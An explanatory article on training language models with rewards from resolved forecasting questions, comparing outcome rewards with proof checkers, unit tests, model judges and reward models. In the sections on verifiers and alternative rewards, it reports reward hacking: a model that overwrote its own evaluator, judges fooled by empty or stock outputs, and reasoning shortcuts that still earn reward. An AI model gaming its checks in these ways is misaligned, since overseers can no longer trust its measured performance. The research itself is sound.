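# Resolved real-world questions as a source of checkable rewards for training AI reasoning

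## Checkable rewards, resolved questions and the argument that joins them

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a way of training language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The model attempts a task several times, a computer program checks each attempt, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Developers have used the method mostly on mathematics and programming, where a program can check whether an answer is right. More recently, several research groups have applied it to forecasting, with a reward that depends on what happened. Some of them argue that elections, court rulings, economic statistics and other news could extend this training well beyond mathematics and code by supplying checkable tasks across many subjects.

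### How a model learns from a checked answer

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, determine the probability of each possible next token, and the model draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce different text each time, and RLVR depends on that variation.

Take a simple problem. A teacher buys 7 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 50 pencils. How many are left? Training on it goes like this:

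1. The model receives the problem as a prompt.
2. It writes several separate answers, each with its working. Researchers call each attempt a rollout. Suppose there are four, and they end in 34, 24, 44 and 38.
3. A program, the verifier, picks out the final number in each rollout and compares it with the known answer, 34. The first rollout earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0.
4. An algorithm adjusts the weights so that the text of the first rollout becomes slightly more probable after this prompt, and the text of the others slightly less.

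The cycle then repeats with other problems, many thousands of times.

A widely used algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's own reward. The difference, called the advantage, determines how much more or less likely training makes that rollout. The average here is 0.25, so the correct rollout has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. If all four had been right, or all four wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the problem.

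The verifier checks only the final answer, so a rollout that reached 34 through two mistakes that cancelled out would earn the same reward as one with no mistakes. The method relies on sound reasoning reaching the right answer more often than unsound reasoning, and so earning more reward over many problems.

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) gave the method its present name. Reinforcement learning for chatbots had usually taken its rewards from a reward model, a second network that learns to predict which answers people prefer. Lambert and colleagues replaced the reward model with a test that gave 10 points for a correct answer and nothing for an incorrect one. Half of their roughly 30,000 prompts were school and competition mathematics, and half were instructions with conditions that a program can test. Scores rose on the benchmarks for those tasks, but the average over all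 their benchmarks did not always rise.

Two months later, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) described a model, R1-Zero, that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained with rule-based rewards alone. A rule checked final answers in mathematics, and test cases checked code. In each of 10,400 training steps, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, about 5.3 million attempts in all. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The team avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because a model in training tends to find answers that score well without being good. That left them without a dependable reward for tasks such as writing, which they described as an open problem.

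### What a forecasting question contains

A forecasting question is about a dated event and has a wording, a forecast date, resolution criteria and, eventually, an outcome. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of whether SpaceX will launch a spacecraft and return it from Earth orbit by June 2024. The forecast date is 12 December 2023, and the forecaster may use only information available by then. According to the paper, the question resolved yes on 14 March 2024.

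Elsewhere in the same paper, the question requires only that a flight reach space and circle the Earth. A craft that circled the Earth but burned up on the way down would count as a yes under that wording and a no under the other, and resolution criteria are meant to settle such cases beforehand.

One example question in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) is who will be confirmed as the new prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July 2025. A line of background says that parliament is due to vote. The written criteria specify the date, the source of truth (parliament's official announcement) and the form of the answer (the full name as announced). The answer, Yulia Svyrydenko, comes from a newspaper's live blog. This question is open-ended because the forecaster has to supply a name, whereas the SpaceX question is binary and needs only a probability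 of yes.

A question becomes a resolved question once a resolver has looked up how it turned out. The resolver may be a person, a fixed rule or another language model. The same question can be used several times with different forecast dates, because the available evidence changes. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made 3,965 forecasting tasks from 1,028 events in this way.

### Why a past event can still lie in the future

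A developer trains a language model on text up to some date, called the knowledge cutoff, and then freezes the weights. In the SpaceX example the cutoff is 30 November 2023, so the weights contain nothing about the flight of March 2024, though people now know how it went. As Chandak and colleagues put it, any event after the cutoff is in the future for the model. Researchers can therefore pose the question as if it were still December 2023 and mark the forecast at once.

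The alternative is to wait for questions to resolve, as the system in *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does on a daily cycle. At 20:00 it collects questions that should resolve the next day and stores the model's searches, reasoning and forecasts. At 20:30 the following day it looks up the outcomes, fills in the rewards and updates the model. The outcomes cannot leak because they do not exist when the model makes its forecasts. But a question that takes six months to resolve would delay its reward by six months, and Chandak and colleagues reject waiting as too slow for training.

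A model asked about a past event may already have the outcome in its weights, or it may find the outcome in the articles and data supplied with the question. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) distinguish these two routes in their survey of the field, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tried to keep outcomes out of the supplied material by using only articles with a publication date before the forecast date. They also state that all their training events resolved after the model's knowledge cutoff, so the outcomes should not be in its weights.

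That assurance is hard to check. They trained a model from the Qwen3 family on forecasts dated July 2024 to January 2025. Chandak and colleagues, who used smaller Qwen3 models, found no official cutoff for the family. When they asked the models, the answers were inconsistent, most often October 2023 or June 2024. The weights were released in April 2025, after the last of those forecasts. Ye and colleagues took a safer approach, training their model only on events after its weights were released on 28 July 2025.

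### Scoring a probability

A verifier can mark an arithmetic answer right or wrong, but a forecast of 80% is neither when the event happens, so it needs a different kind of score. The two standard formulas use *p*, the stated probability, and *o*, the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Log score = *o* · ln *p* + (1 − *o*) · ln(1 − *p*)

A lower Brier score is better. The log score is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero the better.

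| Forecast | Outcome | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Event happens | 0.04 | −0.22 |
| 0.8 | Event does not happen | 0.64 | −1.61 |
| 0.5 | Either | 0.25 | −0.69 |

The two scores differ most in how they treat confident mistakes. The worst possible Brier score is 1, while the log score falls without limit as a forecaster approaches certainty in the wrong answer. For numerical stability, Turtel and colleagues keep probabilities between 0.001 and 0.999, which makes the worst possible log score −6.9. Both are proper scoring rules, so a forecaster gets the best score on average by stating the probability it actually believes.

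Open-ended questions need a variant of the scoring rule, because the model gives both an answer and a probability *q* that the answer is right. Chandak and colleagues award 1 − (1 − *q*)² for a correct answer and −*q*² for a wrong one, where higher scores are better. At a confidence of 0.8, a correct answer scores 0.96 and a wrong one scores −0.64.

Once forecasts can be scored, the training loop is much the same as for the pencil problem. Turtel and colleagues sample four rollouts for each question, each ending in a probability, and use the log score as the reward. Suppose the four probabilities are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. If the event happens, the advantages are +0.41, +0.29, 0 and −0.69, so training favours the reasoning behind the high forecasts. If it does not happen, the advantages are −1.01, −0.31, +0.38 and +0.94, so training favours the reasoning behind the low ones. In the pencil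 problem, the right answer is always 34, so the same four rollouts would always get the same advantages.

A single score therefore reveals little about a forecaster, so researchers look at many forecasts together. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a calibrated forecaster gives many events an 80% chance, about four in five of them happen. To measure calibration, researchers commonly sort forecasts into bands by probability and compare the stated probabilities in each band with the share of events that happened. The average gap is the expected calibration error. A perfectly calibrated forecaster can still have an average Brier score above zero. For example, a forecaster who gives ten events an 80% chance, eight of which happen, has an average score of 0.16.

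A forecaster can also be well calibrated without understanding any single question. The base rate is the share of questions of a given kind that resolve yes. If it is 30% in some collection, a forecaster who answers 0.3 every time is perfectly calibrated over the whole collection and has an average Brier score of 0.21, which is better than the 0.25 of someone who always says 50%. This forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that do not.

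### The argument in five premises

The case for training on resolved questions as a route to better reasoning rests on five claims:

1. Reasoning training is limited by a shortage of domains in which a computer can check the answers.
2. Real outcomes are checkable in the sense that this training needs.
3. A model can learn from these outcomes although chance affects them.
4. Resolved questions are plentiful.
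5. What the model learns from them is reasoning in general, and not only forecasting.

The first and last premises, that checkable domains are scarce and that forecasting skill carries over to other reasoning, are needed only if the goal is to improve reasoning in general rather than just forecasting. If checkable domains are not scarce, developers have less need for resolved questions as a noisier substitute. If the skill does not carry over, they end up with a specialist forecaster.

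Turtel and colleagues state much of the argument. They have a stake in it because their company, Lightning Rod Labs, has its own platform for generating this kind of training data. They say RLVR has stayed within a narrow class of problems because it needs answers that a program can check during training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes the same limit. Turtel and colleagues add that elections and court cases end in results that the public can observe and the model cannot influence. "Time creates free supervision", they write, since nobody has to label anything by hand. Han and colleagues make the same point about cost and add that the questions can span many domains.

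Turtel and colleagues deal with chance by using a proper scoring rule and comparing rollouts that started from identical information. After training, their model's Brier score on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus fell from 0.247 to 0.179. They are more cautious about general reasoning. They suggest the approach could extend to open-ended real-world decisions, but both of their test sets consist of forecasting questions.

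Lee and colleagues also favour training at large scale, but they discuss the obstacles more frankly. Outcomes are noisy and comparable events can be rare. No expert can know early in a close campaign who will win, and American presidential elections happen only once every four years. Most of recorded history also falls before a model's knowledge cutoff, which makes it hard to use for training because a model that remembers an outcome can answer without searching or reasoning. This weakens the claim that questions are plentiful, at least for the newest models. Lee and colleagues also warn that a model can get rewards without reasoning properly more easily here than in other reinforcement learning tasks. Chandak and colleagues make a similar complaint about yes-or-no questions, where they put the chance of success at 50% even when the reasoning is wrong. They wrote open-ended questions partly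 for that reason.

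## Whether reasoning training is short of checkable domains

RLVR has brought its largest gains in mathematics and code, usually explained by the fact that programs can check the answers there. The AI researcher Jason Wei observes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku, for example, takes much longer to solve than to check. Other tasks are about as hard to check as to do, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, and some are harder to check. A new diet takes moments to propose but years to test.

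Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it. He lists five properties that make a task suitable:

- People agree on what a good solution is.
- Checking one solution takes a few seconds.
- Many checks can run at the same time.
- The result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
- The check can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them.

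His evidence is that AI systems have solved most proposed benchmarks, and that nearly all the popular ones have the first four properties. But he notes that a benchmark without those properties would be unlikely to become popular. Popular benchmarks therefore include few tasks that are hard to check, so they provide little evidence of how badly training would go on such tasks.

Resolved questions have most of the properties on Wei's list. Once people know the outcome, a program can use a scoring rule to score and rank thousands of forecasts instantly. Resolved questions are weakest on how closely the score tracks quality, because a good forecast can score badly by chance.

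How easily a task can be checked also depends on how much work someone has put into building a way to check it. Wei points out that an answer key makes a competition problem easy to mark, and that good test cases do the same for a program. *Engineering as Code* (Song, 2026) applies this idea to buildings and machinery, which have plenty of precise rules but whose design files record shapes without the designer's intentions. Checking software cannot determine whether a pipe is supposed to pass through a wall, so it reports many false clashes, and proper review takes hours to weeks. Song proposes writing designs in a text language that a program can check, and describes a prototype that tests a rack of telecoms equipment against 64 rules in under 200 milliseconds. Song leaves training a model with such checks to future work. If Song is right, engineering lacks checkable tasks mainly because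 nobody has built the checkers.

Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that AI systems have used up, or will soon use up, most of the human-written material that could still improve a strong model. They think human ratings do not solve this problem, because a system cannot discover strategies that its raters fail to appreciate. They want rewards to come from the consequences of a system's actions, and they expect "no shortage of grounded signals", including costs, exam results and economic indicators.

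This supports looking for rewards in the real world, but it is weaker evidence that checkable problems are scarce. AlphaProof, one of Silver and Sutton's own examples, started from about 100,000 formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks proofs, so most of its practice material came from within mathematics. Silver and Sutton also have in mind systems that act and observe the results, whereas a model forecasting past events only predicts.

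### Saturated benchmarks, used-up problems and narrow skills

People who say that reasoning training is short of checkable domains often conflate three claims, any of which could be true without the others: that models have saturated the mathematics benchmarks, that training problems in mathematics and code are running out, and that skill learned in those subjects doesn't transfer to others.

Saturation is easy to find on older benchmarks. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, reports training a model with GRPO on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Accuracy rose quickly, then levelled off at 94–95%, where the test no longer separates good models from better ones. But a saturated benchmark does not show that training problems have run out, because a benchmark is a fixed set of test problems and developers can train on other, harder ones.

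A stalled training run is not good evidence of exhaustion either. When the same researchers first trained a model on Countdown, a number puzzle, the reward stayed flat because the length limit cut off every rollout before it finished. The reward rose once they increased the limit.

Better evidence on supply comes from counting the problems a model can still learn from, which are those it solves on some attempts but not others. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) tested about 78,000 openly available mathematics problems and found that only 12.2%, roughly 9,500, were of useful difficulty. The model solved most of the others every time, and it never solved 6.3% of the total. In the paper, training gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, on about 860 useful problems led to higher average accuracy than training it on a mixed set roughly ten times as large.

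A fixed collection of problems therefore becomes less useful for training as models improve. In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026), ordinary RLVR on MATH, a standard set of competition problems, produced negligible improvement in a model with 1.5 billion parameters (weights) that had already been trained in reasoning. The researchers argue that such problems can still be useful if the model starts partway into a failed attempt, where it is more likely to make mistakes and its attempts again earn different rewards.

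Problems that a model never solves can also become useful for training. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) used a teacher to lead models in stages towards full solutions to 128 such problems. For both models tested, training on these 128 problems matched or beat training with ordinary GRPO on 2,000 problems of mixed difficulty, on the average of nine benchmarks.

Developers can also make new problems. *Golden Goose* (2026) turned internet text that has no checkable answer into multiple-choice questions. It counted a question as effective if a 1.5-billion-parameter model answered it correctly on some attempts but not all. By that measure, it added more than 450,000 effective examples in mathematics, code and science, 13 times the number in the collection it started from. The measure is generous, because a model guessing at random among nine options would get at least one of 16 attempts right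 on about 85% of questions.

Problems of the right difficulty become scarcer as models get stronger, but developers have several ways to make more. The failure-prefix and *Golden Goose* experiments used models far smaller than the leading systems, and larger models may exhaust the new problems faster. Still, this is not a general shortage of checkable mathematics.

There is more direct evidence that the skill does not spread far. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) compared several well-known models trained to reason mainly on mathematics with models they had trained on ordinary user requests. The mathematics models scored 10 to 25 points lower on average across three chat benchmarks and one creative writing benchmark. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) also cites work in which reasoning learned through RLVR helped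 much less with general question answering than with checkable problems.

The gap of 10 to 25 points probably overstates how poorly reasoning skill transferred. Some of the mathematics models, including DeepSeek's distillations of R1, learned by imitating a stronger model's reasoning rather than through RLVR. Also, the models they were compared with had trained on the kind of request in the chat benchmarks. The comparison shows that training on mathematics is a poor replacement for training on conversation, but it does not rule out that some reasoning skill carried over.

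Of the three claims, this one gives the strongest support for using resolved questions, because more mathematics would not solve the problem it describes. But if skill learned from mathematics does not transfer far, the same may be true of skill learned from forecasting, which would weaken the wider argument.

### Whether the limit lies in the base model

A competing explanation is that reasoning training is limited by the base model, meaning the model before reinforcement learning. RLVR can only reward answers that the model already produces sometimes. On this view, training makes those answers more frequent but adds no new ability, and more checkable tasks would not change that.

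Researchers test this with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is correct. If a model solves a problem in a share *p* of its attempts, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 2% of its attempts. Its average pass@1 is 2%, and its pass@128 is about 92%. After training, it solves one problem 90% of the time and the other never. Its average pass@1 has risen to 45%, but its pass@128 has fallen to 50%. A user who asks once is now much more likely, on average, to get a correct answer, but the model can solve only one of the two problems.

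This loss does happen in practice, and *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces it to problems that the base model solves only occasionally. The paper argues that training commits the model to one way of answering and removes the rarer attempts that would have worked.

In *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, Alam and Rastogi (2025) found one real gain and one superficial gain. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on two kinds of puzzle, in which it had to find either the largest set of activities that do not overlap in time or the longest rising sequence in a list of numbers. Each puzzle had exactly one best solution. The training and test puzzles had different lengths, and the model made 256 attempts at each test puzzle. In the first experiment, the reward depended only on the size of the set or sequence, not on which items the model chose.

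On the scheduling puzzles, the share for which at least one attempt listed exactly the right activities rose from 0.14 to 0.64. The trained model solved many puzzles that the base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. On the number puzzles, the model soon stopped writing out its reasoning and just stated a length. It became more consistent about the length but remained poor at finding the sequence. It had apparently learned to estimate the length from simple features of the list, such as its range and how often the values rise. These features accounted for about 74% of the variation in the trained model's answers and none of the variation in the base model's.

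When Alam and Rastogi rewarded the exact sequence instead, the share of number puzzles on which the model's most common answer was exactly right rose from about 0.08 to 0.42. The problem had been the verifier, which checked too little of the solution. Outcome rewards carry a similar risk because they score only the final forecast.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, tested whether the choice of training problems determines the outcome. They sorted the problems in MATH by how often a 3-billion-parameter model solved them, then trained separate copies of the model on easy problems, hard problems and the full set. After 512 steps, they measured pass@128 on three other sets of problems.

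| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
| Full set | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
| Easy only | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |
| Hard only | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |

Training on the full set lowered pass@128 on all three tests, which fits the view that RLVR narrows the range of problems a model can solve. Training on hard problems alone raised pass@128 slightly on two of the tests. On MATH-500, the gain of 0.2 points is one problem out of 500. When Nguyen and colleagues trained for up to 2,048 steps on hard problems, the model solved more and more of the problems the base model had never solved, but it stopped solving some easier ones, so its overall pass@128 fell.

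*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) makes a stronger case that RLVR adds ability. Some problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training. This alone does not prove that the ability is new, because a model with a 0.2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt fails 256 times in a row about 60% of the time, and may well succeed in the next 256 attempts without any training. Another experiment avoids this difficulty. When the researchers trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 across two full benchmarks rose above the base model's.

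*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined how models represent arithmetic errors internally and concluded that training changes which answers models give but leaves those representations largely unchanged. *LUMOS* (2026) found that the effect of RLVR depends on model size. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with RLVR solved 74% of unseen school problems and 67% of a set it had seen in training, so it was not just recalling answers. At 32 billion parameters, RLVR's advantage over training a model to imitate written solutions shrank. *LUMOS* suggests that RLVR builds real ability in small models but mostly helps larger ones find in one try what they could already find in several.

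*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* adds a theoretical argument that ordinary RLVR cannot reach an answer to which the base model gives zero probability. But a language model gives almost any text some probability, however small, so in practice RLVR depends on a correct solution appearing within the number of attempts a developer can run.

On balance, RLVR on a mixed set of problems mostly makes existing skills more reliable, and training aimed at hard problems adds a little more. This is a reason to expect less from a new domain, but training on one could still help, because a model may have unreliable skills there that training on mathematics doesn't improve. Nguyen and colleagues argue that RLVR is most likely to add ability in unfamiliar domains, where the model has less to forget. Their training experiments used mathematics and a small image-recognition task, so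 this is still a conjecture for subjects such as politics or economics.

### Rewards for answers that no program can check

Even if reasoning training needs more domains, resolved questions are only one way to reach them. Researchers have developed several other rewards for tasks outside mathematics and code, some of which work on almost any request.

The oldest of them is the learned reward model, which scores answers based on people's past comparisons. Bhaskar and colleagues combined such a model with the written reasoning typical of RLVR, using about 7,500 real user requests. To isolate the effect of the reasoning, they also trained matching models with the same kind of reward that answered without reasoning first. One model with 8 billion parameters averaged 44.0 on three chat benchmarks with reasoning and 35.8 without it. On a test of general knowledge, it scored slightly lower with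 reasoning, at 70.0 against 71.7.

This counts against the scarcity claim, because the reasoning was useful in conversation even though no program had checked an answer. The weakness is the reward, since models in training learn to exploit superficial features that a reward model scores highly, as Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) point out in *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*. The chat benchmarks may share this fault because they also use a model to judge the answers. Some of the measured gain could come from a style that both the reward model and the judges score highly.

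Zhang and colleagues propose multiple-choice questions instead. They take a request with two responses, one of which somebody has already marked as better, show the model both in random order, and ask which is better. A program checks the choice, so this is RLVR, but the correct answer is a preference rather than a fact. On seven benchmarks of open-ended tasks, the method beat training with a reward model by 3.29 points on average for a 14-billion-parameter model and 2.6 points for an 8-billion-parameter model.

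A model can earn half the available reward here by guessing. It also practices judging responses but not writing them. When Zhang and colleagues trained on multiple choice alone, the model's responses became very short. They corrected this by adding a small amount of training with a reward model, so the method still partly depends on what it was meant to replace. The questions in *Golden Goose* have nine options, which reduces the reward from guessing, but someone still has to supply options that are plausible and actually wrong.

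A further approach needs only a reference answer, such as a written proof or a good reply. The model writes its reasoning, and the reward is the probability that it would then give to the reference answer:

reward = ln P(reference answer | question, reasoning)

One training method rewards reasoning more when it makes the reference answer more likely. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, found a version of this method as effective as RLVR on mathematics problems with checkable answers. On long proofs, which no simple program can check, it did better than training the model to imitate the proofs. However, they measured the proof results by the likelihood of the reference text, which is close to what the method trains for, so a model could improve on that measure without writing more valid proofs.

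Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Native Reasoning Models*, explain one way this kind of reward goes wrong. Some earlier methods average the probabilities of the tokens in the reference answer. If an answer has nine easy tokens with a probability of 0.99 each and one hard token with a probability of 0.01, the average is 0.89, so the model gets most of the reward for empty reasoning. If good reasoning raises the hard token to 0.5, the average rises only to 0.94. Wang and colleagues saw training collapse under this reward. They suggest alternatives such as giving more weight to hard tokens or using the geometric mean, which rises from 0.63 to 0.92 in the same example. They trained three models on 200,000 question-answer pairs without written reasoning, and their method outperformed both imitation and the earlier likelihood methods. A likelihood reward still depends on one wording, so a correct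 answer in a different form may earn little reward.

Another option is to have a second model grade each answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria for a good answer. Wang and colleagues object that good rubrics are hard to design and that the grader's ability and biases limit the result. Neither they nor Zhang and colleagues tested a rubric reward, but rubrics are already used to evaluate models. WildBench, one of the chat benchmarks that Bhaskar and colleagues used, has a model grade answers against carefully written criteria. Their 8-billion-parameter model scored 50.4 on it, above the 46.2 of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The small model may have become remarkably good at conversation, or it may have learned a style that this kind of grader scores highly. Training directly on rubric scores would reinforce that style even more.

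### Outcome rewards compared with the alternatives

Outcome rewards differ from all of these because the information that decides the reward comes from real-world events. They also require work, since someone must write the questions, collect evidence from before the forecast date and establish what happened. The ratings below are rough judgements based on how each method works, not measurements on a common scale.

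| Reward | Cost | Delay | Noise | Dependence on a model's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of a reference answer | Low where question-answer pairs exist | None | Moderate; good answers in other words lose out | High; the model in training supplies the probabilities |
| Multiple choice | Low with existing preference data, higher if someone must write the options | None | Moderate; guesses can succeed and preferences can be wrong | Low in marking, sometimes high in preparing the options |
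| Rubric graded by a model | High; criteria to write and a grader to run | None | Moderate; depends on the grader and the criteria | High |
| Learned reward model | High; many human comparisons and a second model to run | None | Moderate; superficial features affect the score | High |
| Outcome reward | Moderate to high; questions, dated evidence and outcomes | None for past events, days to years for future ones | High for any single question | Low in scoring, but often higher in writing and resolving questions |

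Outcome rewards add less the better the alternatives work. For essays, meal plans or proofs, the alternatives apply directly, while forecasting practice would help only if the skill transferred. Outcome rewards have their clearest advantage where accepted opinion may be wrong, because an outcome such as an election result can contradict the experts, the grader and the model. Reference answers, preferences and rubrics contain what people or models already believe, so a model that learns from them tends to learn the mistakes in those beliefs too.

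## In what sense a resolved question is verifiable

The second premise is that real outcomes are checkable in the sense that RLVR needs. The word "verifiable" covers several properties, and a check can have some of them without the others:

1. The check is independent of the model, so the model can change the verdict only by giving a better answer.
2. The check is accurate, so it rarely passes wrong answers or fails right ones.
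3. The result is available when training needs it.
4. A correct method reliably earns the reward.

A proof checker such as Lean comes closest to having all four. It tests every step of a formal proof against fixed rules, and a valid proof always passes. Its weak point is translating the problem into formal language. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, note that Lean cannot check whether the formal statement matches the intended problem. One audit they cite reported 4,833 faults in five benchmarks, including statements that were trivially true and others that nobody could prove.

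Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, so a faulty program can pass if it fails only on other inputs. In one study from the survey, an automated attacker found fixes known to be wrong that still passed the tests for 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. Tests are also independent only if the model cannot edit them. In another study, a small model that could overwrite its own evaluator ended up cheating in 99.9% of attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems.

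A model judge is a language model that reads an answer and decides whether it is good, so the wording of the answer can affect the decision. One judge wrongly accepted 33.6% of incorrect answers to competition mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Judges have also approved a response that contained only a colon. In one training run, 94% of the outputs from the model being trained became the phrase "Thought Process:", because the judge tended to accept it.

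A real outcome is much harder to influence, since even a persuasive forecast cannot change who won last year's election. But when a forecaster weighs the evidence well and correctly gives an event an 80% chance, the event will still fail to happen one time in five, and the forecaster will then score worse than someone who carelessly said 20%. A proper scoring rule favours the careful forecaster only on average, over many questions.

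| Check | Independent of the model | Accurate | Available when needed | Correct method reliably rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Yes | Very, if the formal statement is right | Yes | Yes |
| Unit tests | Yes, if the model cannot edit them | Often pass faulty programs | Yes | Usually |
| Model judge | No; wording can sway it | Varies widely | Yes | Usually, but so are some tricks |
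| Real outcome | Yes for past events | Depends on who looks it up | At once for past events, after a wait for future ones | No, only on average |

Outcomes therefore do best on independence and fail the fourth test. Their accuracy is less obvious, because somebody has to find out what happened.

### The predictor and the resolver

*Future-as-Label*, by Turtel and colleagues, uses a predictor and a resolver. The predictor is the model in training, and it reads only material published up to the forecast date. The resolver is a separate language model with fixed weights, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. It reads later news and archives and decides whether the event happened, without seeing the predictor's forecasts. The log score then turns that yes or no into a reward.

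Turtel and colleagues contrast the resolver with a model judge, which has no more information than the model it grades. The resolver has access to news that did not exist on the forecast date. It also never reads the predictor's text, so the predictor cannot learn phrasing that influences the resolver's decision.

A language model, the resolver, reads reports to determine the outcomes used to grade the forecasts. If the reports are wrong or missing, or the resolver misreads them, the predictor gets the wrong reward. Turtel and colleagues discard questions that the resolver cannot settle with high confidence, but they do not report an error rate for the questions they keep.

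In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) measured the error rate of a similar resolver. Their system wrote 1,499 questions about events in late 2025 and resolved them in January 2026. Three search agents built on Gemini 3 Pro looked up each outcome. They disagreed on 131 questions, for which an agent built on Claude Opus 4.5 gave a further opinion.

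An expert resolved 100 of the questions by hand, which took 13 minutes each on average. The automatic resolver had made four errors. Two were wrong yes-or-no answers, and two were answers to questions it should have annulled because the necessary data were unavailable. Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, cite a rate of 1–5% for an earlier resolver that also used web search.

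Other resolvers do much worse. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, tested three models on 1,189 questions from Kalshi, an American prediction market where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. The best single model agreed with Kalshi's resolution on 82.4% of questions, while always answering "no" would have scored 59%. A vote weighted by confidence raised agreement only to 83.4%, because the models tended to err on the same questions. Letting the models debate lowered agreement to about 76%, which Kota attributes to confident but mistaken models that led others to change correct answers.

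Differences between the two studies probably explain much of the gap. The agents in Bosse and colleagues' system ran their own searches, on questions that had passed strict filters for clarity. Kota's models all read the same search results, at most ten per question, from no later than a day after the market resolved. Subject also mattered, since Kota's models scored above 92% on sports and finance but below 67% on cryptocurrencies and companies.

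Kota also found that accuracy rose to 97.9% on questions where the models agreed with high confidence, but these were only 47% of the total. Discarding uncertain cases, as Turtel and colleagues do, probably improves the labels in the same way, though it also leaves a training set made up mostly of events that are easy to look up.

### What wrong labels do to training

A wrong label reverses which forecasts training rewards. If an event happened but the resolver recorded "no", training favours the rollouts that gave the event the lowest probabilities.

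Occasional mistakes of this kind don't necessarily ruin a training run. Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors mostly slow learning. In one experiment they cite, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of mathematics questions, and a 7-billion-parameter model still reached 72.0% on a test set, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But a different model collapsed when the researchers reversed 30%. Forecasting rewards are also noisy even when the resolver makes no mistakes, so the tolerance for errors found in mathematics may not fully apply to them.

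The worst damage comes from errors that a model can learn to cause. In another experiment, a faulty checker rewarded any answer containing the word "python", and accuracy on arithmetic ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. Outcome rewards should be safe from such errors as long as the resolver never sees the rollouts.

Turtel and colleagues say that their resolver's mistakes only add noise. That holds if the mistakes are random, but some depend on the kind of question. One of Bosse and colleagues' questions asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list by the end of 2025. The Gemini agents answered incorrectly because they found no reports of such additions and assumed there had been none. If a resolver often makes this mistake, a model trained on its answers will learn to give low probabilities to obscure official actions, because it is rewarded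 for predicting what gets into the news rather than what happens.

If the same resolver labelled the test set, this habit would count as an improvement. That is a reason to trust Turtel and colleagues' results on Metaculus questions more than their results on questions their own system labelled.

Wrong labels also change which forecast scores best. If a resolver gets 5% of outcomes wrong at random, an event that is certain to happen has a 95% chance of a "yes" label, so a forecast of 95% scores better on average than one of 100%. Paleka and colleagues prove a related result for the log score, which penalizes confident mistakes so heavily that even a perfect forecaster would do better by avoiding extreme probabilities.

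Developers who know how common such errors are can correct for them. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) adjust training using separate rates for wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers, and report that this improves reasoning. For resolved questions, a developer would need those rates for each kind of question, and measuring them takes a lot of expert time at 13 minutes per question.

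### Questions without a clean answer

Some questions are hard to resolve even for a careful person. On Polymarket, another prediction market, anyone can propose an outcome by putting down a deposit, and the outcome stands unless somebody challenges it within a set period. According to Kota, about 1.5% of proposals are disputed. Holders of a digital token called UMA then vote on the dispute, and those who vote incorrectly lose some of their tokens. A model trained on the result learns to predict how token holders vote, which usually but not always matches what happened.

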